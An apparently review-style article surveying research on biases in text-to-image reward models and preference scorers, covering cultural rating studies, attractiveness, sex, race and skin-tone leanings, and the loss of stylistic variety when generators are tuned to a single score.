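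Raters found some mismatch between the image and the prompt 44% of the time. Of these cases, 68% involved something the prompt had stated and 49% something it had implied, with some images failing on both. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the comments concerned what the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, most concerned unstated details, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes.

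The researchers then compared the raters' marks with several automatic metrics. For how well images matched the prompt, the correlation between two human raters' marks was 0.38, compared with 0.31 for UnifiedReward, a reward model, and 0.30 for VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to judge the image. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.42 between two human raters, 0.31 for VIEScore and 0.28 for UnifiedReward. The metrics did worse on image quality, where the correlation was 0.17 for UnifiedReward and about zero for a model designed specifically to judge quality.

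Nayak and colleagues call these correlations poor. They are low partly because raters from the same country often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was 0.32 for the match to the prompt, 0.28 for quality and 0.36 overall. VIEScore reached about three-quarters of the human level on the overall score.

HPS v2 tracked the overall scores relatively poorly. Nayak and colleagues suggest this is because its training data had too little variety in annotators and prompts, but they didn't test this, and their other results give some reason to doubt it. UnifiedReward was also trained on general human judgements with no special attention to culture. Its backbone's correlation with the overall scores was 0.14 before this training and 0.28 after, so it evidently learned something from general preference data that raters in these countries also cared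 about.

The study provides little evidence on whether taste differs between countries. Raters in Asian countries tended to give lower marks, even for image quality, but each country's raters saw images made from their own country's prompts. The generators may have produced worse images for the Asian countries' prompts, or the raters there may have been stricter. Telling these explanations apart would require people in several countries to rate the same images.

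In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025), three people from each of ten countries compared generated images of buildings, clothes and food from their own country with real photographs. Chinese raters often gave some of the lowest similarity scores, which may likewise reflect either the images or those three people's standards.

*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation method developed with the help of 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers assessed images of their own cultures, such as a birthday party in Uganda or Switzerland, and invited other members of those cultures to check and add to their judgements. The evaluators came from eight countries and disagreed within communities as well as between them, which is another reason not to treat a country as having a single opinion.

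Like Nayak and colleagues, Kiden and colleagues mainly measured cultural fit, which differs from taste because someone can find an image of a wedding accurate but ugly, or the reverse. In CulturalFrames, the overall score correlated at 0.68 with how well the image matched the prompt and at only 0.45 with image quality, so a scorer trained on these ratings would reflect accuracy more than taste.

### AI judges and demographic groups

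Some developers now use general-purpose models to judge images, as the *Intern Lumina U2* team did with Qwen3-VL. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models agree with some groups of people more than others. They compared the judgments of 19 models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen3-VL's predecessor, with the ratings in PARA, a collection of 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people. PARA records each rater's age, gender, education, personality, and experience in art and photography (*On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, 2025).

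The models judged each photograph as positive, normal or negative, and the researchers sorted the human ratings into the same three bands. A model's similarity to a group then depends on how often the two gave the same answer. For each group g, the researchers calculated

alignment(g) = similarity to g − average similarity to all groups in that category

On overall appeal, 17 of the 19 models were closer to women's ratings than to men's. Seventeen were closest to the ratings of people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to those of people with a university education.

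These counts don't show how large the differences were. A model that matched women on 60.1% of photographs and men on 60.0% would count as closer to women. The models also aren't independent tests, since six belong to one family, InternVL2.5, and all 19 were compared with the same human ratings.

The pattern could also arise if the women in PARA gave more high marks than the men. A model that often answers "positive" would then match the women more often, even if its ranking of the photographs were no closer to theirs than to the men's. Comparing the model's ranking with each group's ranking would avoid this problem.

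Li and colleagues also asked the models what emotion a photograph would evoke, with and without information about the viewer. 17 of the 19 models were closest to women's answers without this information, but 17 were closest to men's with it. Stating the viewer's sex worsened the match with women's actual answers for 13 of the 15 models with published figures.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted fear more often for female, younger and less educated viewers. Asking a model to judge images as a woman would is a poor substitute for asking women, because the model may give a stereotype of their reactions.

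### What a balanced panel would change

Suppose 55% of women firmly prefer a glossy image to a muted one and 45% of men do. An all-female panel would score the glossy image higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A panel with equal numbers of men and women would give both images the same score, which corrects the bias towards women's taste.

However, it would do almost nothing about the disagreement. The panel is split evenly between people who want the glossy image and people who want the muted one. If a developer used separate scores for women and men to choose the image, 45% of each group would still get the wrong one. To give everyone the image they prefer, the developer would need to know each person's taste, which models that predict individual ratings try to learn.

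The rating studies suggest that real differences in taste resemble this example more than one with two opposed demographic groups. Balancing a panel by age, sex and country is still worthwhile, because small differences between groups can affect a close ranking, and people from a country notice mistakes that others miss. But few of the studies compare countries properly, and almost none do so for taste in generated images, so future studies may find larger national differences.

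Recruitment can also select for taste directly. People join a photography contest or an AI-art server partly because they like the pictures there, so two panels with the same ages and nationalities could still have quite different tastes. The demographic figures published for HPD v2 and HPDv3 wouldn't reveal such a difference.

A short rating test might show how much annotators' tastes differ. Higashi estimated people's tastes from 10 to 20 judgements each, so a developer could have every annotator rate the same 20 varied images and publish the spread of their tastes. This would cost very little compared with collecting hundreds of thousands of preference labels.

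Such a test could also show how the entry tests for ImageReward and the HPD datasets affect a panel. Higashi found that people whose taste in art was close to the average tended to have near-average taste in fashion and landscapes too, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29. Rejecting applicants who disagree with the majority about one kind of image may therefore make a panel slightly more conventional about other kinds too.

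## Controlled tests with faces: attractiveness, sex, race and skin tone

Unlike rating studies, which show how much people's tastes differ, controlled tests can show which tastes a scorer has picked up. Pictures of people are an obvious choice for these tests because a scorer's leanings can affect who appears in generated images and how they look. Three studies from 2026 tested many of the same scorers for leanings on attractiveness, sex, race and skin tone, and their results don't fully agree.

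### Ranking real faces as if they were generated

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first recruited 51 participants through Prolific, a site for online studies, and kept the answers of 47. Participants ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. They believed that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

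The main test uses only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contains a generator's mistakes, so someone judging fidelity has little reason to favour the better-looking person. Participants still tended to rank that person higher. If attractiveness were unrelated to the rankings, a result at least this strong would occur less than 0.2% of the time under the fidelity instruction and less than 0.1% under the aesthetic one.

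The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time if the wording made no difference). Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked somewhat higher, but familiar faces did not.

Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face first may have led some of them to call it attractive, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge. Asking one group to rank the faces and another to rate them would have avoided this problem.

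The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. From each set they took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one, and treated real and generated faces as two competing generators. They replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times, updating each side's Elo rating after every comparison. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning roughly 67% of comparisons. When they used the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one, the real faces led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning about 52%.

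Mannering and colleagues conclude that relative attractiveness largely determines which face wins. But the two simulations were asymmetric. The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first and only 10 in the second, because participants found the generated faces better-looking overall. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness.

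Participants therefore don't seem to have found the real photographs more convincing. The simulation shows that attractive faces win, but not that they beat images people can see are better. The researchers describe it as evidence of a possible weakness in leaderboards, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

### Changing one facial attribute at a time

To test the scorers, Mannering and colleagues used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. They made four edits per portrait for each of 40 attributes, including "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive", which produced 16,000 images. Every image had the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows which attribute's strength correlated most closely with each score.

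| Scorer | Closest attribute | Correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive (level with "pointy nose") | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes | −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | Blond hair | 0.37 | Not in the top five |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup | −0.33 | Not in the top five |

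"Attractive" is a yes-or-no label in CelebA-HQ, so it already reflects the taste of whoever labelled the portraits. It also overlaps with other attributes that affect the scores. PickScore scored faces higher when they were edited to look younger (0.56) or to wear lipstick (0.51), and HPSv2.1, MPS and HPSv3 all scored faces lower when they were edited to look "chubby" (−0.45 to −0.58). An edit towards "attractive" may change several of these attributes at once, along with skin smoothness or image quality.

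The correlation with attractiveness usually fell when the caption was a description of the face written by another model. With these captions it disappeared for ImageReward, but for the other four reward models it persisted with every kind of caption.

The researchers also tested real photographs, so that the result wouldn't depend on the editing network. They used HPSv3 because it is the only one of these reward models whose training included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces that people had rated for beauty. Attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores.

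A regression that gradually dropped the less useful of 40 attributes kept "attractive" the longest. But attractive people may also have better-lit or more professional portraits, and tests on real photographs cannot rule this out.

### Adjusting the noise to raise the score

A bias in a score matters more if it changes the images people get. Mannering and colleagues tested whether it does, as did Abdel Magid and colleagues in *Bias at the End of the Score*. Both used reward-guided noise optimisation, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) developed in *ReNO* to improve images without retraining the generator.

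The method starts with a random noise pattern, generates an image from it and scores the image. It then calculates how a tiny change in each number of the noise would alter the score, and nudges them all in the direction that raises it:

new noise = noise + η × slope of [K(noise) + λ × score(image, prompt)]

Here η is the step size, λ sets how much the scorer counts, and K keeps the result close to ordinary random noise. If a more dramatic sky raises the score of a lighthouse image, each step makes the sky a little more dramatic. The calculation is practical only with single-step image generators, such as SD-Turbo, because tracing the effect of the noise through dozens of generation steps is slow and unstable.

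Eyring and colleagues ran 50 optimisation steps and combined four scorers, because optimising for only one can produce images that score well but look bad. In their user study, people preferred the optimised SD-Turbo images to the originals 77% of the time. Images generated from the same prompt with different starting noise also became less alike. The two later studies optimised for one scorer at a time, which makes each scorer's biases easier to see but probably exaggerates the biases a user of the combined method would encounter.

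Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps with HPSv2.1. They rated the faces with a network they had trained to predict attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's average HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, even though its images had moved away from the prompt. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so if its score mainly measured how well an image matched the prompt, the faces would have stayed unattractive.

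Optimisation also changed the faces' apparent sex and age. The researchers optimised 300 PixArt-α images from three prompts, which asked for an attractive face, an unattractive face or just a face. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face White both before and after optimisation, so this test couldn't reveal a racial preference.

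Tuning the generators' weights had similar effects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced more attractive faces as training on HPSv2.1 progressed, and so did a generator of celebrity faces trained on PickScore. The celebrity generator's faces also became younger and more feminine, and some that had looked non-White came to look White.

### Sexualised images

To test for sexualisation, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women in ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. They did not ask for nudity in any prompt. A classifier labelled each image as neutral or as containing some degree of unsuitable content, before and after 100 steps of noise optimisation.

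PickScore produced the largest increase. Averaged over three generators, the share of images with unsuitable content rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Classifiers that detect such content may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but a separate measure of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The images included undressing, sexualised poses and nudity.

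The result is consistent with an earlier analysis that found sexualised images of women among users' choices in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. But Pick-a-Pic can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward and the LAION predictor, which weren't trained on it, also increased unsuitable content more for women than for men when used with SD-Turbo. The generators were also trained on web images, and optimising the noise for any reward may move their output towards kinds of picture that are common on the web.

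### Changes of race

A generator asked for "a photo of a doctor" may produce mostly White doctors, which makes any further shift towards White faces hard to detect. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore searched for noise patterns that made the generator produce, for example, a Black woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and both sexes, then optimised the noise with one scorer at a time.

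To classify the results, they compared each image with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and sex. With HPS, 89.2% of the images that had shown non-White people showed White people afterwards, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with untuned CLIP. For images of Black people, the figure was over 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Images that had shown White people nearly always still did.

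The direction of the change depends on the scorer as well as on the generator. When the researchers reversed the optimisation so that it lowered the score, non-White subjects kept their race much more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more images of other groups came to look Black. These results count against the possibility that the search had found unusual noise patterns and that disturbing them in any way returned the generator to its default.

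The comparison between scorers is less reliable. The researchers kept the original method's settings, which weight each scorer differently, so the gap between HPS and CLIP may partly reflect how strongly each one changed the noise. They also used versions of CLIP to find the starting noise and classify the results, and HPS is itself a tuned version of CLIP. Human judgements of the subjects' apparent race would have been a more independent check.

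The changes of sex went in different directions. ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%, whereas HPSv2.1 mostly turned men into women in the test by Mannering and colleagues. Both the scorers and the prompts differed, and a prompt about a pilot or a politician may favour men where a prompt about an attractive face doesn't.

### Matched faces

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing images without any optimisation. They used three collections of generated pictures in which the same face or scene appears in versions that differ mainly in race and sex. They standardised the scores and fitted

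score = b₀ + b₁ × race + b₂ × sex + b₃ × (race and sex together)

separately for each scorer, collection and prompt. If race and sex made no difference to the scores, b₁, b₂ and b₃ would all be close to zero.

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the White version highest and the Asian version lowest, with White men above White women. They did so even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest", so the pattern is not simply a link between White people and favourable words. VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether an image matches its prompt, instead ranked White people highest for favourable descriptions and much lower for unfavourable ones.

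Differences by sex were largest for occupations. Most scorers gave higher scores to the sex that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. But men also scored higher than women in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women didn't score higher than men in mostly male ones. The differences were smaller in a collection that showed people in uniform or at work, perhaps because the clothes and setting provided more evidence of the person's job.

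The researchers acknowledge that matched images can still differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. A generator may also render some groups of people better than others, in which case the scorer could be responding to image quality.

### Lighter and darker versions of the same face

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, by Mingyang Xu of Peking University, tests the effect of skin tone by editing the pixels of a single image, which avoids the other differences between matched images. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin, by 5, 10 or 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, in 54 faces generated by the model SDXL and 210 real photographs. Xu then ran four scorers on every version with the neutral prompt "a photo".

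On the generated faces, the LAION predictor's score rose as the skin got darker. To see how this could affect selection, Xu repeatedly drew four versions, kept the one with the highest score and compared its skin tone with that of a random choice. The table gives the average difference in degrees on a dermatological scale, where a negative number means darker skin.

| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
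|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

A shift of 26 degrees is about one step on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale. The LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin in generated faces, but the effect disappeared in real photographs. HPSv2's shift reversed in real photographs, and PickScore's became smaller. An audit that used only generated faces would have missed these differences.

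On the real photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave the unedited version close to the highest score, and gave lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, meaning that unaltered images score higher than altered ones whatever the resulting skin tone. The scorers rate each image without the original, so the edits presumably lower the score by making the picture look less natural.

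To check this reading, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the skin penalty for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio was clearly different from 1. Neither model, then, clearly penalized a change to the skin more than the same change to the rest of the image.

Results for other edits were less consistent. The LAION predictor penalised blurring about six times as much as changes in skin lightness, but PickScore scored strongly blurred images higher than the originals. ImageReward scored images with shifted colours slightly higher, while HPSv2's scores barely changed with any of the edits. The fidelity explanation fits the LAION predictor well, PickScore less well and the other two poorly.

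Xu tried the same approach on body shape by stretching or narrowing the torso. The scores fell as the distortion increased and were almost unrelated to the body's width, so this kind of editing can't measure a preference about body shape.

The study attributes the false result for skin tone to differences in how SDXL renders lighter and darker people. Those differences would explain a misleading comparison between separately generated images, but this test compared each face with edited copies of itself. The generated faces may instead have been too bright or shiny to begin with, so darkening them looked like an improvement.

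### Why the skin-tone result leaves the race findings standing

Mingyang Xu says the study neither confirms nor refutes what Abdel Magid and colleagues found. Changing the lightness by 15 points doesn't turn a picture of a White person into a picture of a Black person, because hair texture and facial features also affect how people perceive race. Abdel Magid and colleagues had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race for the same reason, and because estimates of skin tone varied with the lighting.

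The two results are also compatible. A scorer could rank natural photographs of White people above natural photographs of Black people and still give any photograph a lower score after the skin in it was artificially lightened. Xu's test would detect only the second tendency.

The study does cast doubt on how well results from generated faces carry over to real ones, and all the matched faces in the race tests were generated. Mannering and colleagues also found a correlation with attractiveness on real photographs, at least for HPSv3. No similar check exists for the racial rankings. But in practice these models mostly score generated images, so a leaning that appears only on generated faces can still affect what users see.

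Xu also looked for differences between the seven racial groups in the real photographs. After correction for the number of tests, only HPSv2 showed any. It tended to give higher scores to lighter versions of White and Middle Eastern faces and to darker versions of Black faces, but the effects were tiny. With 30 photographs per group, the study could have missed moderate differences for the other scorers.

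### How much comes from the annotators

There is fairly good evidence that annotators caused the leaning towards attractive faces. People ranked attractive faces higher, and so did four reward models trained on people's choices, but CLIP, the network that several of those models started from, did not. ImageReward showed the weakest leaning of the five, and its annotators had the most detailed rules about fidelity, which fits the finding that people favour attractive faces less when they have to judge fidelity.

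The other control scorer, the LAION predictor, is harder to interpret. Mannering and colleagues describe it as not trained on human preference data, but people rated all of its training images. If a general human taste for attractive faces were enough to make a scorer favor them, the LAION predictor might have favored them somewhat too. But most of those ratings were of photographs in themed contests, and many of the pictures presumably showed no face.

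CLIP is also the wrong baseline for ImageReward and HPSv3. ImageReward started from a different network, BLIP, which could explain its weaker leaning as easily as its instructions could. HPSv3 also has a different backbone, which the researchers didn't test before tuning.

The leaning could have arisen even if no annotator cared about looks. The training images came mostly from generators that often distorted faces, so annotators who rejected distorted faces would have taught a scorer to favour regular features and smooth skin. But if that were the main cause, ImageReward should show the leaning strongly, since its annotators had to mark deformed bodies, and it doesn't.

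The 47 participants hadn't worked on any of these datasets. Their rankings show that people can bring this tendency to the task, but not that the contractors behind HPD v2 or the users of Pick-a-Pic did. If most people share the tendency, we also learn little from it about whose taste the scores reflect.

The clearest evidence that labels can change a scorer's leaning comes from tests on sex. Cai and colleagues generated images of men and women doing 42 everyday activities, scored them with prompts that said only "person", and compared the tuned scorers with CLIP. They then used the scorers to tune a video generator. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive gap means that images of men scored higher.

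| Scorer | Gap, men minus women | Share of people shown as men after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before training on labels | −0.07 | Not used for tuning |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained on labels that always chose the man | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on labels that always chose the woman | −0.74 | 65% |

Before tuning, about 90% of the people in the videos were men. HPSv2.0 started from CLIP, which had almost no leaning, and developed a strong one after training on HPD v2. The last two rows come from an experiment that reversed millions of labels and kept the images the same. The two scorers diverged widely, so the labels must have caused the difference.

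The strength of a scorer's bias poorly predicts its effect on a generator, though. HPSv2.1 was much less biased towards women than the scorer trained on labels that always favoured the woman, yet it reduced the share of men in the generated images slightly more.

The real annotators' choices lean in the expected direction, but less firmly. Cai and colleagues looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPD v2, annotators favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured women in 11 of 18, but chance alone would produce a majority at least that large, for either sex, about half the time. PickScore's small leaning towards women is also close to CLIP's, so it may not come from Pick-a-Pic's users.

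The findings on race conflict. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people highest, but in tests by Cai and colleagues, both HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 favoured White people slightly less than an even split among seven groups would imply. One study used portraits and scenes with descriptions such as "dishonest", and the other used everyday activities, so the racial leaning may depend heavily on the images and the prompt. It is too early to attribute it to the annotators.

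### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the attractiveness leaning without collecting new labels. If S is an image's score and A is its predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

S + b₀A + b₁

The two constants were chosen so that knowing a face's attractiveness gives as little information as possible about the corrected score, while keeping that score close to the original. For each of five generators, the constants were fitted on 1,000 images of faces and tested on another 9,000. The table shows the correlation between attractiveness and the score before and after the correction.

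| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.2 | LongCat-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.09 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.10 → −0.01 | 0.26 → 0.06 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| PickScore | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.03 | 0.25 → 0.11 |
| MPS | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.31 → 0.00 |

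Subtracting the right multiple of A can always bring such a correlation to zero on the images used for fitting, but it may also remove useful information from the score. If attractive generated faces also have fewer distorted eyes and teeth, the corrected score will penalise some images for being well made. The researchers didn't test whether people agree with the corrected scores more or less than with the originals, or whether a generator tuned on the corrected scores would still drift towards attractive faces.

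The correction also brings in another group's taste, because the network that predicts attractiveness learned from people's labels of celebrities and other faces. And it suits only prompts that don't mention looks, since a user who asks for an attractive face presumably wants the score to reflect attractiveness.

Another approach keeps the scorer unchanged and adds a separate reward for variety when tuning the generator. *HoloFair* (2026) describes rewards for a balanced mix of sexes, ages and races. Together they raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on the paper's own fairness measure from 0.52 to 0.68, and its images matched their prompts slightly better. Developers have to decide what counts as a balanced mix, and Cai and colleagues argue that they should do so with the communities affected.

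## Experiments on whether tuning to one score narrows style

Tuning on a reward model made generated faces more attractive and younger, and it could push other kinds of pictures towards a common style in the same way. This is partly because tuning can make a model almost always produce what only a modest majority prefers.

### From 62% of the labels to 99% of the images

When developers tune a generator to raise its average score, they usually penalize drift from the original by β × KL. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new mix of images has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

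Suppose a generator can produce only a glossy or a muted image of a lighthouse. It produces the glossy one with probability q before tuning and p afterwards. The best p is the one that maximises

p × r(glossy) + (1 − p) × r(muted) − β × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Raising p slightly gains the difference between the two scores. It costs β times the difference between the new log-odds of the glossy image and the old ones. Gain and cost balance when

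log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + (r(glossy) − r(muted))/β

The same reasoning works for any number of images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the general rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score/β)

In the two-group example, 62% of the labels favoured the glossy image, so its score was 0.49 higher. The table shows how that gap would affect the best-tuned generator's output.

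| β | Glossy images, starting from 50% | Glossy images, starting from 20% | Batches of four with at least one muted image, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 29% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 40% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 64% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 97% | 3% |

When β is 1 and the generator starts out equally likely to produce either image, the rule matches the Bradley-Terry formula, so the generator produces each image as often as voters chose it. When β is 0.1, it produces the glossy image about 99% of the time, even if it originally did so only 20% of the time. As β approaches zero, the output narrows to the highest-scoring image.

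For someone who wants the muted lighthouse, 85% of batches of four images would include at least one with β at 1, but only 3% would with β at 0.1. Yet when people see one image at a time, the narrower generator, with β at 0.1, does better. If people's tastes match the labels, it gives a random person the image they prefer 62% of the time, compared with 53% with β at 1. A developer who compares generators on single images therefore has a reason to pick the narrower one.

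These values of β are only illustrations. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.1 can mean strong tuning with one scorer and weak tuning with another. Developers also often stop training before the generator reaches the best mix.

The exaggeration can start earlier, when developers clean the labels. The confidence filter in the earlier example turned a 62% majority into 96% of the remaining labels, which raised the score gap to about 3.2. A generator tuned on that gap would produce the glossy image 96% of the time even with β at 1. To get back to 62%, the developer would have to raise β to about 6.5.

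GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the KL-regularized objective reduces variety whichever algorithm a developer uses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already described the problem in language models. It calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty meant to keep the output in proportion to people's preferences.

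### Styles that disappear even on request

The rule predicts narrowing when the scores differ and β is small, but not how much occurs in practice. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this narrowing on FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They call a generator's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images "preference mode collapse."

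The researchers tuned FLUX with HPSv2.1, the reward model built on HPD v2, using several existing methods. Two of these, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, generate a group of images for each prompt and adjust the generator towards images that score above the group's average. A third, SRPO, uses the score's gradient to adjust the generator directly.

To measure variety, the researchers built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally between faces, art styles, layouts and tones. Each prompt names what it wants, such as an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, a Rococo painting of a fire hydrant, three boats, or a dimly lit scene. Each group of prompts has its own measure:

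- **Faces:** A face-recognition network turns every face into a list of numbers, and the measure is the average similarity between all pairs of faces.
- **Styles:** Another network finds the WikiArt painting closest in style to each generated image. The measure estimates how many different paintings would turn up as matches with unlimited images, divided by the same estimate for real paintings.
- **Layouts:** An object detector finds the objects in several images made from one prompt, and the measure is higher when their positions overlap less.
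- **Tones:** The measure adds up how widely the images vary in saturation, brightness and contrast.

A lower number means more variety for faces, and a higher number means more variety for the other three.

| FLUX.1-dev | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Variety of layouts | Variety of tones | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
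| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score the most and lost the most variety. It lost about three-quarters of the range of styles and more than half of the variety of tones. DanceGRPO lost less, but still more than a quarter of the range of styles. Both also became less accurate in the number, colour and position of objects.

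The prompts specify a style, so these measures reflect both how varied a generator's images are and how well they follow the prompt. A generator that produces its usual style when the prompt asks for Pointillism counts as less varied. This makes the result more serious for users, because they can't recover the lost styles just by asking for them.

People noticed the change too. Twenty evaluators compared all five versions and chose the one whose images best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

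### Correcting the score

Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt of an overly glossy image lowered the image's HPSv2.1 score, bringing it closer to people's opinion. Their method makes a similar adjustment automatically.

The researchers first freeze the generator, FLUX, and learn one fixed shift to the list of numbers that represents the prompt in HPSv2.1, choosing the shift that gives FLUX's existing images the highest scores. They then tune FLUX on the shifted score. FLUX's usual images presumably already score well under it, so adding gloss would raise the score less.

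The corrected version matched or beat the untuned FLUX on all four measures of variety. In a separate study on ordinary prompts, evaluators choosing among the same five versions preferred the corrected one overall 48.2% of the time.

The comparison in the table isn't a fair test of the correction, however, because the amount of training differed. The researchers tuned the generator for 300 steps with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO but for only 20 with SRPO and their own method. Only the two versions with short training kept their variety. Steps in different methods aren't equivalent, but some of the difference in variety could reflect how much training changed each generator.

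In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues reran DanceGRPO with its original settings and changed only the score. With the corrected score, the range of styles rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the variety of tones from 0.259 to 0.437, both higher than in untuned FLUX. But the HPSv2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, close to that of untuned FLUX. The correction may have steered the generator in a better direction or kept it closer to its starting point.

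Mixing in another score also helped in most cases. When the researchers combined HPSv2.1 with CLIP, Flow-GRPO kept three times as wide a range of styles as with HPSv2.1 alone. DanceGRPO kept more variety of faces, layouts and tones, but its range of styles shrank slightly further. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, likewise reports that averaging several reward models' choices reduced the excesses caused by any one of them. When tuned on HPSv2 alone, its generator produced overly bright light, intricate detail and unnaturally vivid colours.

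### Half the variety, with either scorer

Liu and colleagues tuned two older generators, each with PickScore and with HPSv2. They measured variety in several ways, including the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different images in a set.

| Generator and scorer | Before tuning | GRPO | GRPO with a KL penalty | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 44.9 |
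| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 | 45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 | 39.0 |

Variety roughly halved in every case, although PickScore was trained on preferences from volunteers on a web app and HPSv2 on preferences from paid contractors. The Vendi score doesn't show which kinds of images disappeared, so tuning to the two scorers may have removed different kinds.

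The KL penalty helped only a little. Liu and colleagues explain that training calculates the penalty on images the generator currently produces. Once the generator stops producing muted lighthouses, none appear in training, and nothing pushes it to produce them again.

The paper's own method gives each image a bonus for differing from others made from the same prompt, adds noise to the prompts, and leaves unusual images out of each training group. These changes raised the target scores well above ordinary GRPO's and preserved more variety, but the generators still lost at least 39% of their original Vendi score.

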